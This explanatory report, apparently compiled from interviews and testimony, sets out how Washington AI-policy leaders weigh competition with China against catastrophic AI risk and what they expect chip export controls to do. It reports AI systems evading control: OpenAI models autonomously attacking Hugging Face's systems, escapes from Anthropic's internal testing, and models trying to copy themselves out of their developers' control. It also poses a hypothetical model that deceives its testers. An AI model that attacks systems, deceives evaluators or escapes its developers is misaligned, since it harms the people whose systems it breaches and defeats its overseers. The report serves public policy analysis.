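# How leaders of AI work at Washington national-security think tanks weigh competition with China against catastrophic risk

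## Who are these think tank leaders, and which two dangers are they weighing?

Washington's national-security think tanks are research organisations that supply Congress, the Pentagon and the White House with studies, expert witnesses and, often, future officials. Few of them treated artificial intelligence as a subject of its own before the late 2010s. When the founders of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) wanted a whole organisation for new technology and national security, people asked whether they meant a staff of four. Helen Toner, now CSET's executive director, told that story in *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology. Many think tanks now work on AI, and the leaders of that work testify before Congress, brief officials and take government jobs.

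Their work reflects fears that China will gain a decisive military or political advantage from AI and that AI itself will cause a catastrophe, whoever builds it. These fears conflicted publicly in September 2026. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies made new commitments, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Trump on AI Extinction* that President Trump dismissed the warnings of extinction and called beating China the priority. Later that month, three Brookings Institution scholars discussed the dilemma in *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (Brookings, 2026).

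### The seven people

Seven people with long public records on AI and security show how specialists have handled that dilemma. The table gives their posts as of December 2026.

| Person | Organisation and post | Dates | Earlier work | Main funder or employer interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Scharre | Center for a New American Security (CNAS), executive vice president | Joined CNAS after leaving the Pentagon in 2013 | Army Ranger; Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons | Individuals, companies, foundations and governments |
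| Gregory Allen | Decision Tree Research, founder and chief executive | Since 2026; left CSIS in April 2026 | Pentagon's Joint AI Center; Wadhwani AI Center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) | His own research firm |
| Jason Matheny | RAND, president and chief executive | Since July 2022 | White House; US intelligence research; founding director of CSET | US federal government |
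| Helen Toner | CSET, executive director | Interim from September 2025; full post after April 2026 | Open Philanthropy; OpenAI's board | Open Philanthropy, CSET's largest donor |
| Dewey Murdick | Georgetown University, professor of the practice and senior fellow | Led CSET until September 2025 | Homeland Security; US intelligence research; Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | Georgetown University |
| Chris Meserole | Frontier Model Forum, executive director | Since October 2023 | AI programme at Brookings | AI companies |
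| Eric Schmidt | Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), chair | Since October 2021 | Chief executive of Google; Pentagon and federal advisory bodies | His family's philanthropy; his own investments |

Only Scharre and Toner fit the label "Washington think tank leader" without qualification. Matheny comes close, but RAND has its headquarters in Santa Monica, California, as RAND (2022) noted when announcing his appointment. It is also very large and works on much more than AI. A year into his tenure, ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future* described it as federally funded, with nearly 2,000 employees and annual revenue above $350 million.

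Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly chose him as its first director, according to the Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*. Amazon and Meta had joined by 2024, according to BBB National Programs' *Chris Meserole*. Because he speaks for an organisation whose members build the systems in question, his years at Brookings are a better basis for comparing him with the other leaders.

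Schmidt is a founder and funder more than an analyst. He ran Google from 2001 to 2011, and *Dr. Eric Schmidt*, his congressional witness biography of April 2025, also lists a Defense Department role from 2016 to 2020. SCSP, which works on American technological competitiveness, is funded through the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, according to *Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP)*, a Deep Tech Week directory entry. Schmidt has also had a direct financial stake in AI through Alphabet, Google's parent company. *Eric Schmidt*, an encyclopedia article, put his holding at more than $5.3 billion in 2019, when he was chairing the federal government's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

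Allen and Murdick both led AI work at Washington national-security think tanks until recently. Allen announced his departure in CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast* and handed the programme to Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center. Allen's new company studies the geopolitics of strategic technologies, according to *Mr. Gregory Allen*, a speaker biography from the chip-industry conference SEMICON Taiwan. Murdick has moved further from the subject and now leads research into how students can work with AI without losing the habit of thinking critically, according to Georgetown University's *Dewey Murdick*. He made his comments about China in his earlier job as CSET's director.

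Some of these posts have been publicly confirmed more recently than others. Toner's title still included "interim" when she testified to the Senate on 22 April 2026, but CSET has since removed the word from her staff page, *Helen Toner*. RAND (2026) quoted Matheny as president and chief executive two days after the hearing. The most recent dated confirmation of Scharre's post is CNAS's *Defense One Radio, Ep. 200* (2025), from 12 December 2025.

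### Who pays for the work

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that counts risks from advanced AI among its causes, has funded both CSET and CNAS. (It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.) CSET's *Funding Policy* lists it as the only donor of $10 million or more. It started CSET with a grant in January 2019 and later recommended another $8 million for general support. For CNAS, it recommended $116,744 in October 2020 for Scharre's projects on AI and security, and it also lists a grant of about $5.1 million over three years for the think tank's work on AI governance. Toner was a senior research analyst at the foundation before she joined CSET.

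Companies with a commercial stake give money too. *Corporations*, CSIS's list of corporate donors, lists Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman at $250,000 and up. Google, Microsoft and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, are one band lower, and Nvidia, which designs AI chips, gives between $50,000 and $99,999. CSET, which Toner runs, has received a much smaller sum from Nvidia, as well as support from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and from the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, Meserole's organisation.

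Critics have accused some of these funders of shaping US chip policy. The donor lists alone cannot prove or disprove this, and the donors have conflicting interests, since Nvidia and ASML lose sales when Washington restricts exports. The lists do show how small this world is. Matheny founded CSET, and Murdick and then Toner led it after him. Matheny also directed IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research organisation, where Murdick ran programmes. When several of the seven agree, their agreement counts for less than it would if they had never shared an employer or a funder.

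### Losing to China

American worry about China is older than the current interest in AI. Toner told ChinaTalk that around 2017 people in the AI field kept giving her technical reasons why AI development was not a race. In her view, they were overlooking that the US security establishment was already organising itself around competition with China, and that AI was "only one small manifestation" of that. Race framing, or describing US and Chinese AI development as a contest that one side will win, grew out of this wider rivalry. She added that AI companies now use this framing to argue for faster data-centre permits and against regulation.

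Scharre gave the military version of the fear in *Four Battlegrounds*, warning in a passage quoted by a 2023 TIME profile that a United States that moves too slowly "could cede military dominance in a critical new technology" to China. An advantage is decisive if the other side cannot offset it by other means, for instance when armed forces can find targets and break into networks faster than an opponent can respond. The political version is that other governments come to depend on Chinese systems and have to defer to Beijing.

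There is evidence that China's military wants the technology. CSET's researchers analysed 2,800 of the People's Liberation Army's AI contracts and found, Toner said, that state-owned enterprises won the largest ones, while most went to private companies and universities outside the traditional defence industry. The contracts show that the effort is broad, but not how close China is to an advantage that America could not counter.

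### Losing to the machine

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death or worse, through misuse, accident or systems that escape human control. People concerned about this risk often have different causes in mind.

Misuse means that someone uses a capable AI system to cause destruction, such as by making a pathogen. Toner said in 2025 that cyberattacks concerned her more than biological threats, but that she knew well-informed people with access to classified information who were deeply worried about biological threats. Scharre talks more about accidents. He told TIME that accidents with weaponised AI "will happen", because countries are already building AI into their armed forces. Most such accidents would fall well short of mass death, so someone who worries about them is not necessarily worried about catastrophe.

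Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. In the extreme version, it ends in human extinction. This fear was behind the industry warnings that PBS News' *What to know about recent dire AI predictions and calls for safeguards* (2026) set out to explain. Unlike the other routes, loss of control endangers the system's own builders, so winning the race offers no protection against it.

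A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all of them. Toner calls AGI "messy and contested" and prefers to speak of frontier AI, because researchers can test existing systems and extrapolate from them. Compute is the computing power, mostly from advanced chips in data centres, used to train and run AI models. Because frontier models need so much compute, Washington has made chip export controls a central part of its policy. These US rules restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them.

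### The trade between lead and delay

Suppose an American company is six months ahead of its closest Chinese rival and discovers that its newest model deceives the people testing it. If the company holds the model back for four months to find the cause, and the rival keeps working at the same pace, the lead shrinks to two months. A delay of eight months would put the rival two months ahead. This is why people who fear China may resist a pause demanded by those who fear losing control of AI.

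If export controls stretched the lead from six months to twelve, the company could spend its four months on safety and still be eight months ahead. Both people can then support the controls, for different reasons.

The calculation depends on three unstated assumptions. The first is that the rival does not slow down. If Beijing paused for the same four months, the delay would not shrink the lead, which is one reason why official dialogue, meaning talks between governments, and the US-Chinese summits of 2026 matter to the argument. The second is that competitors do not narrow the lead in other ways. They can do so through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Toner commented in 2026 on growing American concern that Chinese companies do this. The third and most important is that the leading company uses its extra months for safety work rather than for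 building the next model.

How much a month matters also depends on how fast AI improves. Toner described to ChinaTalk a scenario in which an automated AI researcher makes ten years of progress in six months. Then a short delay could decide the contest with China, and a short lead could leave almost no time to fix a dangerous system. She thought AI was more likely to stay "jagged", very good at some tasks and poor at others, which would slow progress. In that case, taking a few months for testing would have little effect on the competition.

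Competition can also directly worsen the second danger, an effect the subtraction omits, because a company with a small lead has a reason to skip tests. Scharre told TIME that a lack of coordination, through national regulation or international treaties, could produce a dangerous arms race, and that some future systems might be "simply too dangerous to build or deploy". He conceded that his concern with accidents was a minority position among his peers, because "the national-security establishment tends to prioritize staying ahead of competitors."

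### How to read what they say

A position can be attributed to a person only if that person said, wrote or signed it. An organisation's report is evidence of what its researchers concluded, but its director may disagree with it. Toner told ChinaTalk that she comes from the AI safety community but that most of her team at CSET is not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming soon. CSET also states in its funding policy that it does not advocate for policies, although its publications may include researchers' assessments of which actions would help. Recommendations in CSET papers are therefore weak evidence of Toner's views, as her remarks are of CSET's.

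Among a person's own statements, a book or opinion article usually deserves the most weight, because the author chose the subject and had time to choose the words. Prepared testimony is just as deliberate, but a committee chooses the subject. CSET's *Dewey Murdick* records that Murdick appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee at a hearing on "Countering the People's Republic of China's Economic and Technological Plan for Dominance". A witness at that hearing would naturally talk about China, and saying little about runaway AI would not show that he was unconcerned about it.

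A good interviewer can press leaders to rank the two dangers, which none of them would volunteer to do in writing, but spoken answers are less precise and editors trim them. A co-signed paper shows which recommendations all its signatories could accept, often in wording that none of them would have chosen alone, but it is poor evidence of how strongly each signatory supports them.

Headlines and summaries need the most caution because someone other than the leader wrote them. CSET lists an October 2025 appearance by Toner under the title "Will the U.S. LOSE the AI Race to China?" and a February 2026 one under a title about the race risking a "Hindenburg-Style Disaster". A reader who relied on the titles would think she had switched from one fear to the other in four months. RAND's *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022) summarised Matheny's priorities on taking office as strengthening the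 competitiveness of democracies, preventing technological disaster and countering "Truth Decay", RAND's name for the declining role of facts in public life. The list includes both dangers and puts competitiveness first, but the order comes from a RAND article, and Matheny may not have meant it as a ranking.

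## How seriously do they take losing control of AI, compared with losing to China?

Scharre, Matheny, Toner and Schmidt have all said in public that AI could cause a catastrophe. They disagree about how it would happen and about how much a lead over China would help. Scharre worries about the speed of automated war and about weapons that small groups could build, Matheny about engineered pathogens, and Schmidt about what governments might do to each other on the way to superintelligence. Toner also warns that efforts to keep AI safe could put too much power in too few hands, a danger that the usual comparison between losing control of AI and losing to China leaves out.

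### Scharre on wars that people cannot stop

When TIME profiled Scharre in 2023, he talked mostly about accidents. In late 2025 he gave 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global risks, a fuller account of how people could lose control. He said that an army that waits for human approval of its targets may lose to a faster one that lets machines choose them, even if the slower army makes better decisions. Both sides then have a reason to remove people from the process, whatever their commanders prefer. Scharre thinks that in 30 or 40 years this could lead to battles that people watch but cannot direct.

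He compares this with the stock market, where trading algorithms react to one another in milliseconds and sometimes cause sudden crashes. Exchanges have circuit breakers that halt trading, but armies have no equivalent, so a "flash war" could escalate faster than anyone could intervene. People might be unable to end the fighting even if every weapon worked as its designers intended and no machine had goals of its own.

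Scharre takes more extreme scenarios seriously but asks how they would work. He called it "kind of bonkers" to dismiss the idea that AGI could transform society within a few decades. But he thought society would probably need to be more digitally connected, and armed forces much more automated, before an AI system could take over a country. He found it easier to imagine AI gaining control of companies or of the information people see. He called the use of AI for cyberattacks and to design biological weapons "the scary stuff." He thought the worst outcomes unlikely, but they included a pathogen that kills billions.

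He also said that security experts in Washington will study a long US-Chinese war, with limited nuclear use, in great detail. But if he describes an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory, spreads across the internet and shuts down a power grid, people tell him he has watched too many movies. He noted that they said the same about drone swarms 15 years ago and now take those seriously.

Part of Scharre's scenario came true within a year, though no power grid failed. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced that it had detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack, according to the newsletter *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), which also covers escapes from Anthropic's internal testing. Scharre had said in his interview that models sometimes tried to copy themselves out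 of a developer's control but were not yet good enough at software engineering to succeed, which was much less reassuring after the July attack.

### Is there a race at all?

In the same interview, Scharre denied that the United States and China are in an AI arms race. He said academics use the term for above-normal military spending driven by rivalry between two countries. He cited a Bloomberg estimate that AI received about 1% of the Pentagon's budget and said, "That's not even a priority."

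The figure is weaker evidence than he suggested. It was a couple of years old, and the Pentagon had no reliable figure of its own to check it against. It also measures the size of spending, while an arms race depends on how fast spending grows and why, and a small share of a budget can grow very quickly. The estimate does show that officials who called AI their top priority were not funding it like one. Scharre still fears what he calls an arms race in speed, in which each side automates because the other might, and that could happen without a large budget.

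His stronger argument is about adoption. He said that if American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, but the US military is five or perhaps ten years behind the frontier in its use of AI, then a one-year advantage "means nothing".

That goes slightly too far, because the laboratory lead has some value. If both countries' armed forces take five years to adopt what their own laboratories invent, a one-year American lead in the laboratory means the People's Liberation Army (PLA) will field each new capability a year after the Americans do. If the PLA takes four years, the lead disappears, and if it takes three, China is a year ahead. A modest difference in adoption speed can therefore cancel the lead, and Scharre thinks it is unclear which country will adopt AI better.

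A more recent estimate strengthens his case. In February 2026, Toner told CNN (2026) that Chinese companies usually followed new American models within about three to nine months, though she called the gap hard to measure. On that estimate, the PLA could match the US military by adopting AI only three to nine months faster. The estimate excludes any models that companies in either country have not released.

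Scharre's argument is weakest in cyberspace. He expects armed forces to hand over control to machines much sooner there, because they can adopt new software without building ships or aircraft. If adoption takes weeks, a three-month lead matters a great deal.

Toner has a different reason for rejecting the race framing. In September 2025 she told 80,000 Hours that she agreed the two countries were competing, but that a race has a finish line and coming second in one is worthless. Some people in AI think the finish line is AI that can improve itself, since whoever built it first might pull further ahead with each generation. Toner thought this possible but far from clear. If there is no finish line, a company gains little by skipping safety tests to save a few weeks.

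She also said the United States was not on track to stop China from stealing its best models. If China can copy a model, the United States gains less by taking risks to train it first, although it would still have more compute to run the model.

Remler, one of Scharre's colleagues at CNAS, dislikes describing AI competition as a race because he thinks it makes Americans too relaxed about Chinese AI. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) argues that a Chinese system able to run a cyber campaign on its own threatens the United States whether or not an American system is better. He thinks rankings make Americans complacent when their lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks, so he wants the government to test what Chinese models can do in absolute terms. He also says that researchers and regulators have focused on American developers, inflating the risks of their technology while giving Chinese developers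 "a free pass".

Remler's evidence includes a finding that agents based on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company, were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents based on American models. That is a good reason to test Chinese models more closely, but it does not show that anyone had exaggerated the risks of American models. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face the month after *Red Lines* came out. Scharre commented on drafts of the report, but its conclusions are Remler's alone.

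### Would regulation hand China the lead?

Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* in June 2023 that fear of China was a poor reason to leave American AI unregulated. American companies and some officials were warning that regulation would let China overtake the United States. The three replied that Chinese developers were well behind, relied heavily on American research and faced strict censorship rules of their own.

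They put the gap at two to three years. Toner later said this estimate came from Chinese investors and others in China. By September 2025 she thought it was "clearly not right anymore", but she still stood by the conclusion. Her estimate fell again in 2026.

| Date | Source | Estimated Chinese lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Toner, Xiao and Ding | 2 to 3 years | Views of Chinese investors and others |
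| September 2025 | Toner | 6 to 12 months | Time taken to match OpenAI's reasoning models |
| February 2026 | Toner | 3 to 9 months | Pace of model releases |

These estimates measure different things, so the table shows a direction but not a precise rate. Toner warned in 2025 that comparisons were murky, partly because OpenAI sells a complete product while Chinese companies often release only the model. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within about three months, but Toner knew of no Chinese equivalent to that model's successor nine months after OpenAI previewed it.

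The 2023 argument is harder to defend when the American lead is months rather than years, because even a short delay could now use it up. But some rules, such as a requirement to publish safety tests, need not delay anything. Toner calls transparency "everyone's favourite consensus recommendation".

The effect of regulation also depends on how China keeps up. Toner told CNN that Chinese companies were "relentlessly fast following" American ones. If they catch up mainly by reproducing what American companies have already done, slower American progress would slow them too, and regulation would be more likely to produce a tie than a Chinese lead. But if they can advance just as quickly on their own, the companies' warning is sound.

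### Toner on control, and on who has it

The "Hindenburg-style disaster" warning that CSET attached to Toner's appearance comes from the same CNN interview, but the phrase was not hers. Michael Wooldridge, an AI professor at Oxford, had told the *Guardian* that a major incident could destroy confidence in AI, just as the Hindenburg fire of 1937 ended interest in airships, and the presenter asked Toner for her view.

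She neither adopted nor rejected the comparison. She was struck that the people building AI were the ones warning most loudly about it. She said they feared attacks on critical infrastructure and harm to children's mental health, and also feared that more sophisticated systems "might escape our control entirely". She was describing the engineers' fears and gave no odds of her own. Seven months later, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

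When asked in 2025 whether AI was a tool or something more, she said "I don't know yet". The answer matters because a tool has no agenda of its own. People could misuse it or use it to dominate others, but it could not take over. She thought the armed forces had barely begun to consider AI as anything other than a tool.

Toner disagrees with many people in AI safety about how to respond to the risk that AI could escape control. One response is to let only a few well-supervised organisations build it. She sees the logic, but says that small groups with great power have usually been bad for everyone else. She thinks both dangers may be serious and that reducing one can make the other worse, so she describes her view as the more pessimistic one, although people sometimes mistake it for optimism about AI.

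### Matheny, pathogens and the nuclear comparison

Matheny made his clearest statement on catastrophic risk in a June 2023 interview, which Schneider and Hauser (2023) published that December as *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy*. When asked what he would study if he had a year to run his own research team, he chose guardrails for AI and synthetic biology comparable to those on nuclear technology, which allow countries to produce energy while making it harder to build weapons.

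Explaining his concern about biology, he said COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans and caused over $10 trillion of economic damage, although it killed fewer than 1% of the people it infected. Some pathogens kill up to 99%. Advances in synthetic biology allow scientists to engineer how lethal a virus is, how easily it spreads and how long people transmit it before they have symptoms. Pathogens, AI and malicious software can all replicate, so a problem can double in size several times before a government reacts.

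He called it "pretty stunning" that so many leading researchers had signed a statement describing AI as an extinction risk. The signatories disagreed about how AI might cause extinction, he noted, with some worried about AI-designed weapons and others about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. He therefore favoured measures that would help in many scenarios, such as safety testing, better laboratory security and caution about releasing models openly, since a developer cannot take back an openly released model that turns out to be dangerous.

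He sees China partly as a source of the same risk. He argued that the Soviet Union built biological weapons that made no strategic sense because people in its laboratories wanted prestige and interesting work. He wanted RAND to expand its team of about 30 China specialists so that it could study how Xi Jinping gets information and where Chinese decision-making might fail. He compared the team's size with the nearly 100 Soviet specialists at the peak of the Cold War. Someone who thinks this way can worry about both China and catastrophe, since a badly advised rival could cause one.

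Toner thinks the nuclear comparison misleads people about misuse. Non-proliferation, or stopping a dangerous technology from spreading, can work for nuclear weapons because they need scarce materials, but the compute needed to match a given AI capability falls quickly once someone has achieved it. She expects many groups to be able to build a model within two to five years after it first appears. Stopping them would require intrusive monitoring of chips and of what people do with AI, and she thinks a determined attacker would succeed anyway.

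Her alternative is an "adaptation buffer", the time between when experts can forecast a specific dangerous capability and when it becomes widely available. She thinks governments should use that time to strengthen defences, for instance against pandemics and cyberattacks. Her interviewer objected that good defences against engineered pandemics may not exist. She replied that non-proliferation still would not work, and pointed to other protections, such as police surveillance of terrorist groups and checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

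The narrow gap between American and Chinese models is a problem for both Remler and Toner. Remler points out that Chinese developers release systems that anyone can download. If those systems match American ones within three to nine months, restrictions on American companies will not contain a dangerous capability for long, and governments will have little time to prepare. Toner's buffer starts with a forecast, so it can be longer than the gap between models, but only if governments act on forecasts. She conceded that short buffers might leave too little time and did not offer the idea as an answer to AI systems that escape control.

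### Schmidt's case for mutual sabotage

In March 2025 Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argued against an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a congressional commission on China had endorsed a few months earlier.

The argument starts from a scenario in which Beijing learns that the United States is close to AI that can conduct AI research without people, and so improve itself rapidly. The project could give Washington a military advantage that China can never offset, or Washington could lose control of the system and harm China along with everyone else. Beijing therefore has reason to stop the project whether or not it expects the Americans to succeed, and Washington would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one.

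Each country also has the means to stop a rival's AI project. It could start with espionage, move on to covert sabotage of training runs and, in the extreme, bomb data centres, which are large and difficult to hide. A government that expects such sabotage has little to gain from racing to superintelligence, so it holds back. The authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They combine it with non-proliferation to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, and with efforts to make the United States more competitive.

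Critics doubt that a rival could tell when to act. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a breakthrough in AI research may leave no visible trace, so a country could attack too early or too late. The proposal relies on spies for this information, since AI companies employ many people and have weak security. Spies could plausibly learn what a project is doing, but they are less likely to learn how close it is to superintelligence, which its own researchers may not know.

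An attack on a data centre could also start a war between nuclear powers. Three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, warned of escalation soon after the paper appeared. To limit this danger, the paper recommends that governments spell out in advance how they would escalate, begin with cyberattacks and build data centres far from cities. These steps would help, but they require rivals to discuss their sabotage plans fairly openly. Sabotage may also only delay a developer, who can keep copies of its models elsewhere. A rival would then have to attack repeatedly, risking war each time.

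CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026) challenges the premise that superintelligence would settle the contest. It argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons and influence, and might fail. If leaders in Beijing believed this, they would have less reason to risk a war by attacking an American project. Yet the report advises Washington to rehearse when it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Like Schmidt and his co-authors, CNAS evidently expects governments to consider such measures. The report treats large-scale loss of control as one of five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power, alongside economic growth and new military capabilities.

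Five months after *Superintelligence Strategy* came out, Schmidt and Selina Xu argued in the *New York Times* that Silicon Valley was too fixated on AGI, while China was gaining by putting existing AI to practical use. Toner told 80,000 Hours that two of CSET's senior China researchers, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, had replied that China was pursuing both AGI and practical uses. She agreed but saw little evidence that China's leaders were as committed to AGI as the top American companies. Official documents leave this unclear because the Chinese term for AGI also means general-purpose AI.

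Schmidt's two positions are compatible, because a country can avoid a sprint to superintelligence and still compete to use AI in factories and hospitals. His emphasis has shifted from what would happen if someone came close to superintelligence to what the United States loses by focusing almost entirely on it.

### Allen, Meserole and Murdick

Allen addressed both dangers as early as 2017, when he and Taniel Chan wrote *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a Harvard study for Matheny, who then directed IARPA. Allen and Chan proposed three goals for US policy: to preserve technological leadership, support peaceful uses of AI and reduce catastrophic risk. In that list, they did not say which goal should give way if the goals conflict.

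In 2018, while at Brookings, Meserole wrote about AI and the security dilemma, in which one country's attempts to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind. When he joined the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, he said the world needed to better understand how to develop and evaluate the most powerful models safely. He mentioned neither extinction nor China in that statement. Murdick's Senate testimony was about Beijing's technology plans, and it doesn't show whether he fears losing control of AI more than losing to China.

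Scharre, Toner, Matheny and Schmidt all set out the positions described here before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, so these statements don't show how the attack affected their views.

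## What do they expect chip export controls to achieve?

Chip export controls apply to AI chips and the machines that make them. Only ASML makes the best-known of these machines, the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuit patterns. People who fear losing to China and people who fear losing control of AI can both support the controls, but a rule that suits one group can frustrate the other.

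### From ZTE to the H200

The current controls began with Chinese telecommunications companies. In April 2018 the first Trump administration restricted sales to ZTE, which makes phones and network equipment. It also moved to keep EUV machines out of China. SMIC, China's most advanced processor maker, had reportedly ordered one that April. In 2020 the administration cut Huawei off from TSMC, its Taiwanese chip manufacturer. Allen (2025) told senators in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that these early steps mattered a great deal. Huawei had launched an AI chip in 2019 using a manufacturing process that Nvidia's AI chips did not reach until 2020.

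In October 2022 the Biden administration went much further, restricting China's access to advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment in general. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule. In June 2026, Washington briefly placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models. In November 2026, the administration formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

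Trump has changed his policy on chip exports several times. In April 2025 his administration halted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within US limits, and three months later it allowed them again, according to Becher in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. After meeting Xi Jinping later that year, Trump said he would permit sales of the more powerful H200. Officials began reviewing applications one by one in January 2026 and approved ten Chinese buyers, with a 25% tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States.

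Beijing then became the main obstacle. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. By November about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter, but its interim chief executive said it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

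That same month Washington tightened the rules on renting computing power. Chinese companies had been using American chips in data centres abroad without having to own the hardware. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, about 760 H200s would reach the threshold, while the largest AI cluster in March 2025 had more than 200,000 chips. According to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion.

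Smuggling makes the effect of all these rules hard to judge. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity, more than a large nuclear reactor produces, have ended up in China. They point out that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records exporting to China. Much of that gap arises because China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where they go first. The category also includes ordinary servers. But servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, a price that fits AI servers. The trade data are good evidence that a large number of AI servers reach China, but weaker evidence of exactly how many.

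### What are the controls for?

Toner told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that there was "very little clarity and very little agreement" about the goal of the controls. Officials first spoke of China's military and its human rights abuses. She thought data-centre chips were an odd target for those concerns, because a drone carries a much smaller chip and recognising faces or voices does not need a giant cluster. Officials later said they wanted to stop China from building very advanced AI, which made more sense to her. By 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, was defining victory as a larger American share of the chip market, which would make every chip sold to China a success.

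Her objection to the military argument is weaker now than when she made it, because autonomous hacking runs on large models in data centres and, since the attack on Hugging Face, is no longer a hypothetical military use. CyberScoop linked the November rule to growing concern about AI's role in hacking and in designing biological weapons.

Allen and Scharre mainly want the controls to preserve an American lead. Allen called the difference in computing resources the largest single advantage the United States has over China. He thought it possible, "perhaps even likely", that without the Biden controls the first cluster of a million AI chips would have been built in China. Scharre also counts compute as an American advantage, unless the United States sells China the chips.

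In testimony to Congress in 2023, Matheny proposed research into controls built into AI chips that would prevent people from training large models without safeguards. These controls would limit dangerous development by anyone who used the chips, including Americans.

Schmidt has supported controls for both reasons. In 2021, the federal commission he chaired called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment as part of a plan to stay ahead of China. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote in 2025, also recommended that governments track AI chips to keep terrorists from using them. Murdick and Meserole have said little in public about what chip controls should achieve, and their organisations' work does not establish what they think.

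### Allen's case for controlling the machines

Allen testified to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on 2 December 2025, speaking for himself and not for CSIS. He said the most important American controls were those on advanced chipmaking equipment. A country that can make its own chips no longer depends on others for the newer ones it will need within a few years.

His main evidence was SMIC, which he said had been stuck at 7 nanometres for years because it lacked EUV machines, and might remain there for years more. The number refers to a manufacturing generation, and later generations fit more computing into the same space and use less power. Allen thought Chinese chipmakers might have caught up with the world's best if Washington had not blocked the machines. That is a judgement about what would have happened, but SMIC's order for an EUV machine in 2018 shows that it was trying to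 catch up.

To show that the chip controls also hurt Chinese companies, Allen quoted Chinese executives, who had no reason to praise American policy. A vice-president at Tencent's cloud business called limited computing resources the "most severe problem". Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Allen added that, according to Liang, the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result.

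The last of these claims is the weakest. In ChinaTalk's translation of his July 2024 interview, Liang attributed the extra computing to less efficient model designs, training methods and data. Better chips alone would not fix those problems. His complaint about the chip bans is clear even without the number.

Toner agrees with Allen about equipment, and she judges any control by what the other country would do instead. Refusing to sell China light bulbs would be pointless because it could buy them anywhere, but controls on EUV machines and chip-design software make sense because very few companies can supply either. She and Allen also think Washington has carried out its policy badly. Toner said that officials had neglected the equipment controls while the debate focused on chips, and that her colleagues could not understand why the government had granted some of the licences.

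They differ over what controls on chipmaking equipment make possible. Toner said these controls would keep China dependent on American chips, which she considered strategically sound. By her reasoning, a government could still sell China some chips if it tightly controlled the equipment. Allen wants to deny China the best chips too.

### Would China have become self-reliant anyway?

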